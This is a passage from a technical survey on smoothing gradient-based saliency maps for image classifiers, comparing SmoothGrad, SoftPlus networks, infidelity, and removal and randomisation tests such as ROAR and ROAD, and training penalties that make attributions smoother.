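The estimate is also only loosely linked to the gap. Mehrpanah and colleagues justify the link by showing that the two scale in the same way when the kernel becomes very sharp or very smooth. This doesn't guarantee that the method with the larger change in expected frequency has the larger gap on a particular network.

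### Softening the ReLU

The second column of the table is the most interesting, because it suggests a way around the trade-off. Mehrpanah and colleagues trained networks with SoftPlus in place of the ReLU:

$$\mathrm{SoftPlus}(x;\beta) = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\big(1 + e^{\beta x}\big)$$

SoftPlus replaces the jump in a ReLU's slope with a gradual rise, and it approaches a ReLU as $\beta$ increases. On four datasets, with ten random seeds each, the expected frequency of the raw gradient rose with $\beta$ on average, as the theory predicts.

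With $\beta = 0.9$, the raw map had an expected frequency of 0.202, well below the 0.286 that SmoothGrad reached on the ordinary ReLU network. Its gap is zero because it was not smoothed. A readable map can therefore be the exact gradient of the network it describes, so readability and faithfulness do not always conflict.

But the map is faithful to a different network. A hospital that already uses a ReLU classifier learns nothing about it from a clean map of its softened counterpart. Changing the network can also reduce its accuracy. To make the networks in their main comparison perform equally well, Mehrpanah and colleagues stopped training each one once it reached a set validation accuracy, which was only 60% on full-size Imagenette pictures. When they removed this limit and trained for about 200 epochs, the softened networks were less accurate than the ReLU networks.

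Speckle also has sources other than the activation function. Batch normalisation greatly strengthened the high-frequency part of the gradient, and skip connections strengthened it slightly. In vision transformers trained on Imagenette, the expected frequency was slightly lower with ReLU (0.239) than with GELU (0.248), a smoother activation, which is the opposite of what the theory predicts. Mehrpanah and colleagues suggest that transformers may correspond to a different kernel from the one in their proof.

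### A measure on which the smoothed map wins

The formal versions of the argument all assume that the raw gradient is the correct answer. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, start instead from what a map should be able to do, which is predict how the output responds to meaningful changes in the input. If $I$ is a random change, they define the infidelity of a map $\Phi$ as

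$$\mathrm{INFD}(\Phi) = \mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(I^{\top}\Phi - (f(x) - f(x - I))\big)^2\Big]$$

The product $I^{\top}\Phi$ is the change in output that the map predicts, and $f(x) - f(x-I)$ is the actual change. Lower values are better.

For the rippled function at $x = 0$, the raw slope is 11 and the SmoothGrad slope at a noise level of 0.05 is 1. Which one predicts better depends on the size of the change:

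| Change in $x$ | Actual change in output | Predicted by the raw gradient | Predicted by SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.011 | 0.011 | 0.001 |
| 0.01 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.010 |
| 0.5 | 0.474 | 5.5 | 0.5 |

The raw gradient's predictions are clearly better for changes of up to 0.01. For a change of 0.5, its prediction is more than ten times too large, while SmoothGrad's is off by about 5%.

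Yeh and colleagues also found the map that minimises infidelity for any given set of changes. The problem is an ordinary least-squares fit, with the solution

$$\Phi^* = \big(\mathbb{E}[II^{\top}]\big)^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}\big[I\,(f(x) - f(x-I))\big]$$

They rewrite the second factor as an average of integrated gradients between the altered and original inputs, weighted by $II^{\top}$. The best map is therefore a smoothed version of integrated gradients.

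If $I$ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, this is the least-squares slope that SmoothGrad estimates at the same noise level. With enough noisy copies, SmoothGrad therefore always scores at least as well as the raw gradient on this version of the measure, although it can never score better on gradient matching.

Yeh and colleagues measured sensitivity, the largest change in a map when the input moves by up to a small distance $r$. A map that gives the same scores for every input has zero sensitivity but is useless, so they looked for smoothing that lowered sensitivity without increasing infidelity. They report that smoothing lowered both in most cases, which contradicts any general claim that a more stable map must be less faithful.

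Yeh and colleagues say that the smoothing has to be restrained. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, infidelity fell at first as they smoothed more, then rose again. The function $f(x) = \sin(x) + 0.1\sin(100x)$ shows how this can happen. At $x = 0$, increasing $x$ by 0.5 raises the output by 0.45, but the raw gradient predicts a rise of 5.5. SmoothGrad with noise of 0.05 removes the ripple caused by the second term and predicts 0.50. With noise of 2, it also removes most of the trend from the first term and predicts only 0.07.

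### Each method fits a different set of changes

LIME can be adapted to add Gaussian noise to every pixel instead of blanking superpixels. With enough equally weighted samples, its linear fit then converges to the SmoothGrad map, but the two methods converge at different rates. For a linear model with three inputs, SmoothGrad finds the exact gradient from one noisy copy, while a linear fit with a constant term needs at least four.

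This equivalence weakens the objection to surrogates. Few people think of a LIME score as a corrupted gradient, since LIME openly approximates the model over a chosen set of alterations. SmoothGrad does the same thing, and so does the raw gradient over a vanishingly small neighbourhood. Yeh and colleagues show that several other methods fit the pattern too, in some cases after multiplying the map by the input:

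| Changes to the input | Map with the lowest infidelity |
|---|---|
| One pixel at a time, by a vanishing amount | Raw gradient |
| Gaussian noise on every pixel | SmoothGrad |
| One pixel at a time, set to zero | Occlusion |
| Random sets of pixels set to zero, with suitable probabilities | Shapley values |

No linear map can be best for all of these changes unless the model is linear in the relevant region. Two methods may therefore disagree without either being wrong, because they describe the model's response to different changes. In the zigzag example, the raw scores of 4 and −2 and the smoothed score of 1 are all correct slopes over the distances used to calculate them.

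A weakness of this reply is that the lowest possible infidelity may still be high. For the function $x^2$ at $x = 0$, the raw gradient and SmoothGrad both give a slope of zero, although any change to $x$ raises the output, so it is hard to call either map faithful. It is better to report the map along with how much of the variation in the output it fails to predict.

The choice of changes can also favour smoothness indirectly. Yeh and colleagues propose removing square patches from photographs, because removing scattered pixels loses little information when their neighbours remain. This is reasonable, but suppose every alteration changed two neighbouring pixels by the same amount. For a model that uses only the first, $S = 2x_1$, the maps $(2, 0)$, $(1, 1)$ and $(0, 2)$ would all predict the change in output perfectly. The measure would not show which pixel the model used, so a user could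 choose the smoothest map without a worse score.

Finally, SmoothGrad is optimal when the changes to the image are Gaussian noise on every pixel at once. Few users want to know how a classifier responds to such noise. They usually care about removing an object, changing a texture or covering a watermark, and a good fit to random noise doesn't guarantee a good prediction for any of these.

### What should the map be faithful to?

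The third premise of the argument, that a map of a different function misreports the model, also counts against the raw gradient. The raw gradient is also the gradient of a simpler function, the straight line or flat plane that touches the model's surface at one point. At $x = 0$, for example, the raw gradient is the same for the rippled function and $11x$, just as SmoothGrad gives the same result for the rippled function and $x$. Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, note that a gradient is completely faithful only where the model has no curvature, and that greater robustness need not mean less faithfulness.

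If the raw gradient isn't automatically faithful to the model, smoothing it doesn't necessarily reduce faithfulness. A larger fidelity error then shows only that the smoothed map is further from the raw one. Judging whether it has become a more or less useful description of the model requires a test with some other standard. So FORGrad's reported gains on removal tests don't conflict with its departure from the raw gradient, whether or not those tests are sound.

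Several of the critics' claims still hold. A smoothed map can be badly wrong about the effect of small changes, so it does not suit someone who wants to know how an attacker could alter a prediction with invisible noise. Increasing the smoothing noise can also make different networks' maps more alike, which removes differences that an auditor may be looking for. The MNIST result shows that a map made with too much noise fails even by the standard most favourable to smoothing.

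Giving credit to a pixel that cannot affect the output is an error under any reasonable standard. SmoothGrad does not make this error, because if the score never depends on a pixel, the gradient there is zero for every noisy copy, and so is the average. Methods that spread scores across the image, including blurring, superpixel averaging and Grad-CAM, can make it. Grad-CAM highlighted the disconnected strip in Taimeskhanov and colleagues' experiment.

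A claim that a map is faithful is usually incomplete until it specifies which changes to the input the map should predict. A SmoothGrad map with 15% noise describes the model's average response around heavily altered pictures, so its caption should give the noise level. Before using such a map to argue that a classifier relied on a watermark, a user should cover the watermark and check whether the score changes as the map predicts.

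## Testing whether a smoothed map still describes the model

Covering a suspected watermark tests one claim about one picture. Researchers judge whole maps with standard tests that alter the picture or the network, or that use a task for which they already know the right map. A smoothed map can pass one of these tests and fail another, and smoothness itself can affect the results of several of them.

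### Deletion and insertion curves

Deletion removes input elements in order of their scores, highest first, and insertion restores them to an empty picture in the same order. Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026), in *Learn to Rank*, define the two scores as average outputs:

$$\mathrm{Del}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} f\big(x^{(k)}_{\text{del}}\big),\qquad \mathrm{Ins}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} f\big(x^{(k)}_{\text{ins}}\big)$$

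Here $N$ is the number of elements, $x^{(k)}_{\text{del}}$ is the picture after $k$ removals and $x^{(k)}_{\text{ins}}$ is the empty picture after $k$ restorations. The empty picture may be a black image, a grey image or a blurred copy of the original. A good map has a low deletion score and a high insertion score. Both scores depend only on the order of the elements, so multiplying a map by ten changes neither.

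The model $f = 3a + 0b + 2c + 0d$ outputs 5 when all four inputs equal 1. Its attribution map is $(3, 0, 2, 0)$. Averaging each score with its immediate neighbours gives about $(1.5, 1.67, 0.67, 1)$, which ranks the unused input $b$ highest.

| Ranking | Order of removal | Output after each removal | Deletion score | Insertion score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw map | a, c, b, d | 2, 0, 0, 0 | 0.50 | 4.50 |
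| Smoothed map | b, a, d, c | 5, 2, 2, 0 | 2.25 | 2.75 |
| Average over all orders | – | 3.75, 2.5, 1.25, 0 | 1.88 | 3.13 |

The smoothed map does worse than a random order on both scores because the inputs that matter alternate with inputs that don't. If the model were $3a + 2b$ instead, the same averaging would give $(2.5, 1.67, 0.67, 0)$. The order would stay the same, so smoothing would not worsen either score.

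Setting an input to zero in this model only removes its contribution, but in a real network it can have other effects. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with a constant colour. The classifier's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new network trained on such pictures reached 63.53%, so most of the information was still there, but the original network couldn't use it. A steep deletion curve may therefore show only that the network classifies damaged pictures poorly.

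Removing scattered pixels can exploit this weakness. Schinagl and colleagues train a network to produce maps with good deletion and insertion scores. They warn that optimising individual pixels would lead the network to exploit high-frequency artifacts, so during training they rank the cells of a coarse grid and penalise isolated peaks. Their maps are compact partly because of these precautions.

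### Removing pixels and retraining

Hooker and colleagues' answer to the damage problem is a test called remove and retrain, or ROAR:

1. Train a classifier and compute a map for every training and test picture.
2. In each picture, replace the highest-scoring 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the pixels with the mean value of each colour channel.
3. Train five new networks from random weights on each altered dataset.
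4. Measure their accuracy on the altered test pictures. The lower it is, the more information the removed pixels carried.

They tested 18 methods with ResNet-50 classifiers on ImageNet, Birdsnap (bird species) and Food-101 (dishes). The SmoothGrad variants used 15 noisy copies of each picture. In a companion test, they kept the highest-scoring pixels and replaced the rest, so higher accuracy is better. On unaltered pictures, accuracy was 66.65% for Birdsnap and 84.54% for Food-101.

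| Ranking | Birdsnap, top 90% removed | Food-101, top 90% removed | Birdsnap, only top 10% kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 38.12 | 68.37 | 37.24 |
| Edge detector | 44.33 | 69.58 | 44.81 |
| Raw gradient | 56.08 | 78.36 | 57.51 |
| SmoothGrad | 65.02 | 83.14 | 64.64 |
| SmoothGrad, squared | 12.40 | 8.34 | 55.32 |
| VarGrad | 9.23 | 15.69 | 55.03 |

Removing the 90% of pixels ranked highest by SmoothGrad reduced the new networks' accuracy by less than two percentage points. On this test, plain SmoothGrad was worse than the raw gradient and far worse than a random ranking, while the squared and variance versions were far better than random. Hooker and colleagues noticed that these two versions seemed to remove whole objects, but they left explaining their success to future work.

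The sign of the gradient explains part of the gap. Hooker and colleagues ranked plain SmoothGrad by its signed scores, so the pixels with the most negative gradients were removed last, although they may matter as much as those with the most positive ones. Squaring moves them to the top of the ranking. But squaring a single map without averaging made it only slightly better than random, so the sign can't be the whole explanation. Smilkov and colleagues discarded the sign before displaying SmoothGrad maps for photographs, and the poor result may not apply to maps treated this way.

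The last column is odd because plain SmoothGrad, the worst of the six rankings at choosing pixels to remove, is the best at choosing pixels to keep. Hooker and colleagues considered the keeping test a weak way to tell methods apart, but there is a reason for the contradiction.

Another drawback of retraining is that the new network may use pixels the old one ignored. Suppose that $b$ always equals $a$ in the data for the four-input model, and that $a$, $c$ and $d$ vary independently with equal variance. The raw order removes $a$ and $c$ first. A retrained model can then recover the term $3a$ from $b$ and still predict $9/13$, or 69%, of the variance in the output. The smoothed order removes $b$ and $a$ first, so a retrained model can recover only the term $2c$ and predict $4/13$, or 31%, of the variance. After two removals, the smoothed map scores better on ROAR, even though it gives its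 top score to an input the original model never used.

Hooker and colleagues checked their test on artificial data with 16 features, of which only four carried information about the label. They ranked those four last, the worst possible order, and removed features in that order. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, but with retraining it held until they began removing the informative features. They took this as evidence for retraining. But all 16 features share a strong noise term, and a least-squares model can use the other twelve to cancel it, so the early fall without retraining may correctly reflect what the fitted model relied on.

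### The shape of the holes

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, found that the shape of the removed area can reveal the class. Suppose a classifier must tell whether an object is on the left or right. Removing the pixels that a good map highlights leaves a hole on the correct side, and a retrained network can get the answer from the hole. Accuracy then stays high, so the good map gets a bad score. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) describes this as a spurious correlation between the mask and the label.

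Rong and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 using the masks alone, with no pixel values. Accuracy reached almost 80% with masks from integrated gradients with SmoothGrad, compared with 85% with full pictures. This could explain Hooker and colleagues' contradictory results. If the outline of a SmoothGrad mask reveals the class, a retrained network will do well whether the pixels inside the outline are missing or are the only ones left.

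Rong and colleagues describe the problem with mutual information, written $I$, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. For the class $C$, the mask $M$ and the filled-in picture $x'$,

$$I(x';C) = I(x';C\,|\,M) + I(M;C) - I(M;C\,|\,x')$$

The left side limits the accuracy that a retrained network can reach. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixel values, which the test should measure. The second term is the information in the mask. The third term is the information the mask would add to the filled-in picture. When the holes are plainly visible, the mask adds nothing, so the third term is zero and does not offset the second.

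To fix this, they make the holes hard to see. They fill each missing pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, then add a little noise. Each of the four direct neighbours has a weight of 1/6, and each of the four diagonal ones has a weight of 1/12. If neighbouring pixels are missing too, they solve the equations for all the missing pixels together.

This changed the ranking of the methods. The table gives the rank of integrated gradients and its three averaged versions, with retraining:

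| Method | Fixed colour, most important removed first | Fixed colour, least important removed first | Neighbour filling, either order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| With VarGrad | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| With squared SmoothGrad | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| With plain SmoothGrad | 4 | 1 | 1 |

When the most important pixels were removed first, filling the gaps from neighbouring pixels moved plain SmoothGrad from last place to first. It also put the squared and variance versions below the unsmoothed method, the reverse of what Hooker and colleagues had found. Across eight methods, the rank correlation between removing the most important pixels first and removing the least important first rose from −0.01 to 0.61.

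Retraining also made much less difference. Rankings with and without it correlated at 0.84 when the most important pixels were removed first and at 0.94 when the least important were. Rong and colleagues therefore dropped retraining and called the result remove and debias, or ROAD. Evaluating one method took 33 seconds instead of 65 minutes. ROAD also tests the original network, which is the one the map should describe.

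More consistent rankings aren't necessarily more accurate, because every version of the test that uses neighbour filling has the same weaknesses. Adjacent pixels in CIFAR-10 have a correlation of 0.89, so averaging the neighbours of an isolated missing pixel restores it almost exactly, but a large missing block becomes a featureless patch. Removing the same number of pixels therefore does much less damage when they are scattered.

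### Randomising the network's weights

Another kind of test changes the network instead of the picture. Adebayo and colleagues randomised the weights of Inception v3 in 17 stages, starting at the output. In a second test, they trained networks on shuffled labels, which a network can memorise for its training pictures while doing no better than chance on new ones. A map that shows what a network has learned should change in both tests.

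Training on shuffled labels substantially changed the raw gradient and SmoothGrad maps. Guided backpropagation's clean maps had hardly changed when the weights became random, and after training on shuffled labels the method still gave positive scores to most of a handwritten digit. Someone debugging a broken classifier could conclude from such a map that nothing was wrong.

Bansal and colleagues also found that guided backpropagation hides differences between networks. The raw maps of their ordinary ResNet-50 and its adversarially trained counterpart had an average structural similarity of 0.239. When they used guided backpropagation for the ordinary network, the similarity rose to 0.377.

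The result for integrated gradients depends on how the tester treats negative scores. With absolute values, the maps stayed similar after randomisation, and a bird's outline was still visible after several stages. With signed values, the rank correlation fell to zero almost at once. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) also reports a correlation near zero after randomising only the last layer. Integrated gradients multiplies the gradients by the pixel values, so the picture remains visible in the map whatever the weights are.

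Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object that these tests reward noise. The structural similarity index for two maps $A$ and $B$ contains the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB}+C_2}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+C_2}$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is their covariance, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances and $C_2$ is a constant. If a method returned fresh random numbers every time, the covariance would be about zero and the similarity very low. The method would pass the test with top marks, although its maps contain no information. Raw gradients resemble noise in many networks, so part of their success may have the same cause.

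They also object that a faithful map should not change completely when the upper layers are randomised, because the lower layers stay intact. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the lake can't affect the output whatever the upper layers do, and a good map will leave it blank before and after randomisation. In ResNet-34, skip connections also carry signals past the randomised layers, so the class scores before and after randomisation were clearly correlated.

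Binder and colleagues then covered regions of each picture with patches from a blurred copy. Guided backpropagation predicted the effect on the output better than the raw gradient and integrated gradients, although it does worse than both in the randomisation test. The patches were 15 pixels wide, which may suit smoother maps. Even so, a method that carried no information about what affects the output should not have outperformed the other two.

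Weight randomisation is therefore good for rejecting methods whose maps stay the same whatever the network has learned, but poor for ranking the others. It is biased against smoothed maps because smoothing tends to make maps more alike, so a smoothed map may appear to depend less on the weights than the raw map it came from.

### Planting evidence

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that guided backpropagation failed because of the pictures. A handwritten digit is the only thing in its image, so a trained network and a random one may both respond to it, and their maps may correctly look alike. They designed tasks in which the right map differs from what an untrained network would highlight:

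- They added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to pictures of digits. One network learned to name the digit and another to identify the addition.
- They placed two small ImageNet photographs side by side. One came from a group of five classes that determined the label, such as espresso, and the other from a group that didn't, such as baboon.

Guided backpropagation and the raw gradient both produced maps that highlighted the object that determined the label. For networks not trained on the task, the maps highlighted both photographs in a pair. Guided backpropagation can therefore depend on what a network has learned. However, the evidence is example maps with no overall score, and the network for the photograph pairs reached only about 77% accuracy, so it may not always have used the correct half of the pair.

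Planting evidence in the input comes closest to giving a known answer about what the map should highlight, provided that the network uses that evidence. To check that it does, the tester should remove the planted object and confirm that accuracy falls to chance. Taimeskhanov and colleagues avoid this uncertainty by disconnecting a strip of the input, so that nothing in it can affect the output.

A smoothed map that succeeds on a planted object may not succeed on other kinds of evidence. Most designers plant something compact, such as a digit or a photograph, which is easy for a smoothed map to highlight. A tester should also plant evidence in small, separated spots to find out what smoothing destroys. The four-input model is a small example of such a task, and smoothing moved its top score to an unused input.

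### How removal tests favour smooth maps

In 2026, a revised version of *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* by Song, Cha and Seo (2023) measured how much the shape of the removed area matters. They removed random parts of the pictures in CUB-200, a collection of bird photographs, either as scattered pixels or as one rectangle, and retrained. Neither choice contains any information about a model. Accuracy, in per cent, was:

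| Share removed | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered pixels | 75.56 | 72.69 | 70.99 | 67.72 | 61.95 |
| One rectangle | 65.86 | 43.84 | 28.15 | 17.05 | 5.33 |

The random rectangle would score far better as an explanation under ROAR than the random pixels, because removing scattered pixels leaves neighbours that carry nearly the same information, as $b$ did for $a$ in the modified four-input example. Removing a rectangle takes out a pixel and its neighbours together.

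Song and colleagues then blurred finished maps slightly and ran the tests again. Blurring improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD score in 78 of 81, so filling holes from neighbouring pixels, as ROAD does, did not solve the problem. Grad-CAM was an exception, probably because its maps are already coarse. Across the unblurred methods, the total variation of the mask accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in ROAR accuracy, depending on the dataset and the share of pixels removed.

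Their theoretical argument is based on the data processing inequality, under which processing a signal without outside input cannot add information to it. A blur uses neither the model nor the picture, so a blurred map can't contain more information about the model than the original map. A better score after blurring therefore doesn't prove that the map is more informative.

A gain from smoothing can still be real. A removal test uses only the ranking of the pixels, and speckle can obscure useful information in that ranking. Averaging may recover it, just as averaging noisy measurements gives a better estimate without adding any data. A map of random numbers can serve as a control, since it contains no information about the model. If blurring improves its score as much as the real map's, the gain comes from the shape of the mask.

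Tests without retraining can favour either speckled or smooth maps. Scattered deletions produce strange images that may confuse a network quickly, which improves the scores of speckled maps. Insertion tends to favour maps that highlight connected areas, which fits Gong and colleagues' results with superpixels.

Patch size also affects the result. Bansal and colleagues slid a grey square over a picture of a tennis ball and recorded where covering it changed the score. When the ball was 84 pixels wide, squares of up to 29 pixels had almost no effect, so the map was blank. When the ball was 19 pixels wide, larger squares made the important area look larger than the ball. Removal tests that use patches are limited in the same way. A map can't score higher for detail finer than the patches, and small patches may miss evidence that is available to the network in several places.

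### Four kinds of removal in breast MRI

For their 2026 breast scan study, Poolpol and colleagues used 1,022 scans, each of a single breast, and trained a transformer to label them as having no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. They then ran the deletion test on 116 test scans with four kinds of removal. Three painted patches with a fixed brightness, and the fourth, attention masking, blocked the patches inside the transformer. Gradient attention rollout combines the transformer's attention weights across layers with gradients for the class. Lower scores are better:

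| Ranking | Black | Lowest brightness in the scan | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |

HiResCAM scored slightly worse than random with black patches but clearly better with attention masking. The black value was ten standard deviations below the mean, far outside the range of the real scans, so the patches probably disrupted the network wherever they were placed. Someone who tested only with black patches could have concluded that none of these maps was very useful.

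The top two methods ranked in one order with black patches and in the reverse order with the other fixed values, and they tied under attention masking. These differences are small, and the 95% confidence intervals overlap in every column. The order also depends on how much of the curve is included. Over the first 30% of removals, gradient attention rollout scored 0.110 and Grad-CAM 0.117.

Grad-CAM gave more diffuse maps than the other methods in the example of a malignant tumour, but it did at least as well as any of them with attention masking. The network may really use a broad area around the lesion, or a test that removes whole patches may fail to penalise a diffuse map. Varying the patch size would help to distinguish these explanations, but Poolpol and colleagues did not do this, and they did not test SmoothGrad. The classifier was right only 57% of the time, so its maps may not be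 typical of a stronger model's.

### A protocol for a smoothed map

The following procedure is for someone who has a trained network and wants to know whether smoothing has helped or harmed its maps.

1. **Fix what the maps explain.** Use one network, one set of pictures and one rule for choosing the class. Choose the settings on other pictures. Decide whether to rank by signed or absolute scores, and treat every map the same way.
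2. **Sweep the noise level.** Include zero, which gives the raw map as a control, and several levels up to the usual 10% to 20% of the value range. At each level, use enough copies for two independent runs to give nearly the same ranking.
3. **Add maps that know nothing about the network.** One is a random order of pixels. Another is a map of random numbers, blurred until its total variation matches that of the smoothed map. The smoothed map of an unrelated picture is a stricter control, since it has the same texture and the same tendency to highlight the centre.
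4. **Remove pixels in two ways.** Neighbour filling and a blurred copy are reasonable choices for a convolutional network. For a transformer, one of the two should block patches inside the network. Run deletion and insertion with both, and repeat them with a smaller and a larger patch.
5. **Randomise the weights.** Compare the smoothed maps before and after, and compare that similarity with the similarity of smoothed maps for unrelated pictures. If the randomised network's map is almost identical to the original, reject the method for debugging.
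6. **Plant evidence if there is time to train a network.** Plant a compact object in one version of the task and separated spots in another.

The blurred random map is the control that researchers most often leave out, and it can change the conclusion. Suppose the deletion score falls from 0.30 for the raw map to 0.24 for the smoothed one. If blurring also lowers a random map's score from 0.45 to 0.40, most of the improvement could come from the shape of the mask. If the random map's score stays at 0.45, smoothing has probably improved the ranking of the evidence.

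When the two kinds of removal disagree about whether smoothing helped, the report should give both results, because choosing the more favourable one afterwards would be a form of tuning. A noise level is much better supported if its map beats the raw map under both kinds of removal, and by more than blurring improves a random map, than if it merely gives the clearest picture.

A report should include the test settings because small changes to them can change the scores. Bansal and colleagues found that changing the width of a sliding patch by one pixel made its localisation error vary by about 10% of the average. In LIME, changing the number of superpixels caused 130 times as much variation in the insertion score as changing the random seed. For a smoothed map, the report should include the noise level, the number of copies, the seed, the treatment of negative scores, any blur or enlargement,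 the replacement values, the patch size and the share of pixels removed. Song and colleagues recommend also reporting the map's total variation, so that readers can see when the best-scoring map is also the smoothest.

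## Training the model so that its raw maps are smooth

SmoothGrad, blurring and pooling leave the network unchanged. The alternative is to train a different network whose raw gradient map is readable without processing. The map then describes the trained network itself, not a surrogate. Mehrpanah and colleagues take this approach by softening the network's ReLUs. Most other methods change the training images or add a penalty to the training loss.

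However, the smoother map describes only the retrained network. Suppose again that two neighbouring pixels always have the same value in the data, and that a model computes the score $2x_1$, whose gradient is $(2, 0)$. Retraining might produce $x_1 + x_2$, which gives the same score on every picture in the data and has the smoother gradient $(1, 1)$. That map is exact for the new model but wrong for the old one, which ignores $x_2$. Painting only the second pixel black halves the new model's score but doesn't change the old model's.

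Retraining suits a developer who can still choose which network to use, but it can't explain a decision that an existing network has already made.

### Noise in the training pictures

The simplest method adds fresh Gaussian noise to each training picture and keeps the label. For a linear model with weights $w$ and a squared-error loss, the effect is easy to calculate:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(w^{\top}(x+\varepsilon)-y)^2\big] = (w^{\top}x-y)^2 + \sigma^2\lVert w\rVert^2$$

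Adding noise to the training pictures penalises the squared size of the gradient. With noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the penalty is $4\sigma^2$ for the model $2x_1$ but only $2\sigma^2$ for $x_1 + x_2$, so training would favour the second model, which has the smoother map. A small amount of noise has roughly the same effect in a deep network that fits its training data closely. The noise also discourages ripples in the score, because all noisy copies of a picture share one label, and a score that swings between them can't match that label on every copy.

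Smilkov and colleagues tried this on handwritten digits. The maps looked cleaner, and cleaner still when they also applied SmoothGrad to the retrained network.

Training with this kind of noise penalises large gradients, whether or not they are rough. If one pixel predicts the class and its neighbours carry no information, spreading weight onto the neighbours increases the penalty, so training favours keeping that pixel as an isolated dot in the map.

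### A penalty on rough attributions

Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, penalise roughness directly. An attribution prior is a term in the training loss that depends on the model's own attributions. For pictures they use total variation, which mask methods apply to a mask:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) + \lambda\sum_{\ell}\sum_{i,j}\big|\phi^{\ell}_{i+1,j}-\phi^{\ell}_{i,j}\big| + \big|\phi^{\ell}_{i,j+1}-\phi^{\ell}_{i,j}\big|$$

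Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the usual loss, $\phi^{\ell}_{i,j}$ is the attribution of pixel $(i,j)$ in training picture $\ell$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Training adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ to minimise the sum. Unlike noise, this penalty rewards a network for spreading weight onto uninformative neighbouring pixels if the loss of accuracy is small enough.

The attributions come from expected gradients, a version of integrated gradients that draws its baselines from the training data instead of using a black picture:

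$$\phi_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x',\,\alpha}\left[(x_i-x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\right]$$

The baseline $x'$ is a random training picture and $\alpha$ is a random number between 0 and 1. Ordinary integrated gradients would need many gradients per picture at every training step. Erion and colleagues draw one baseline and one point on the path, which takes one extra gradient. Each estimate is poor, but the errors average out over many steps.

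The method divides each map by its standard deviation before computing the total variation penalty. Otherwise, a network could reduce the penalty by shrinking its attributions without changing its predictions, since dividing every attribution by 1,000 also divides the total variation by 1,000.

They tested the method on MNIST with a small convolutional network and on CIFAR-10 with VGG16, training five networks for each setting. They chose the penalty strength that gave the smoothest attributions while keeping test accuracy within 10% of the ordinary network's. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 0.93 to 0.85, but the retrained network was more than twice as accurate as the ordinary one when they added strong Gaussian noise to the test images. It was also more robust on MNIST. A penalty on the total variation of raw gradients, with its strength chosen by the same rule, produced less robust networks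 on both datasets.

With a stricter limit of 1% on the loss of accuracy, the retrained CIFAR-10 networks reached an accuracy of 0.925, against 0.930 for the ordinary ones. Robustness then improved modestly, as it did when raw gradients were penalised. Most of the benefit in the main result therefore came with the loss of eight percentage points of accuracy.

The noise test is better evidence than the maps, because it measures the network's behaviour. If training had changed only the appearance of the attributions, we would not expect the network to handle noisy pictures better. But the test doesn't show that the network now relies on the object. Erion and colleagues say that the smoother maps often highlight the object's structure better, but that is a judgement about how plausible the maps look. The penalty would favour a smooth patch of background just as much.

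In another experiment, they trained a model to predict how cancer drugs affect patients' cells, and penalised differences between the attributions of genes known to interact. Predictions improved, but when they replaced the real gene network with a random one, the improvement over an ordinary neural network was no longer statistically significant. Image studies could use a similar control by penalising differences between the attributions of randomly paired pixels. If that gave the same robustness to noise, the robustness would not be due to the smoothness of natural objects.

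### Penalising curvature

A map changes between two similar pictures because the gradient changes, and the gradient's rate of change is the function's curvature. The Hessian $H$, the matrix of second derivatives, describes this curvature. If $\xi_i$ are its eigenvalues, changing the picture by a small distance $\delta$ changes the gradient by at most about $\delta\max_i|\xi_i|$. For example, the second derivative of $f(x) = x + 0.1\sin(100x)$ reaches 1,000, so changing $x$ by 0.001 can change the slope by about 1.

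Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution*, add the largest eigenvalue to the training loss:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}(x,y;\theta) + \beta s\,\max_i\xi_i\big]$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty and $s$ is a scaling constant. The scores of a ReLU network have no second derivatives to penalise, since they are linear between one switch of a unit and the next. The researchers instead use an approximate Hessian of the training loss, which they compute from the gradients of the class scores and the class probabilities.

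This substitute weakens the link to the maps. For two classes, its largest eigenvalue is

$$p(1-p)\,\lVert\nabla S_1-\nabla S_2\rVert^2$$

where $p$ is the probability of the first class. The first factor is 0.25 at $p = 0.5$ and about 0.01 at $p = 0.99$, so a network can lower the penalty by becoming more confident, even if the gradients of its scores stay the same. It can also lower the penalty by making the gradients smaller. The formula does not include the jumps in the gradient that occur when ReLUs switch.

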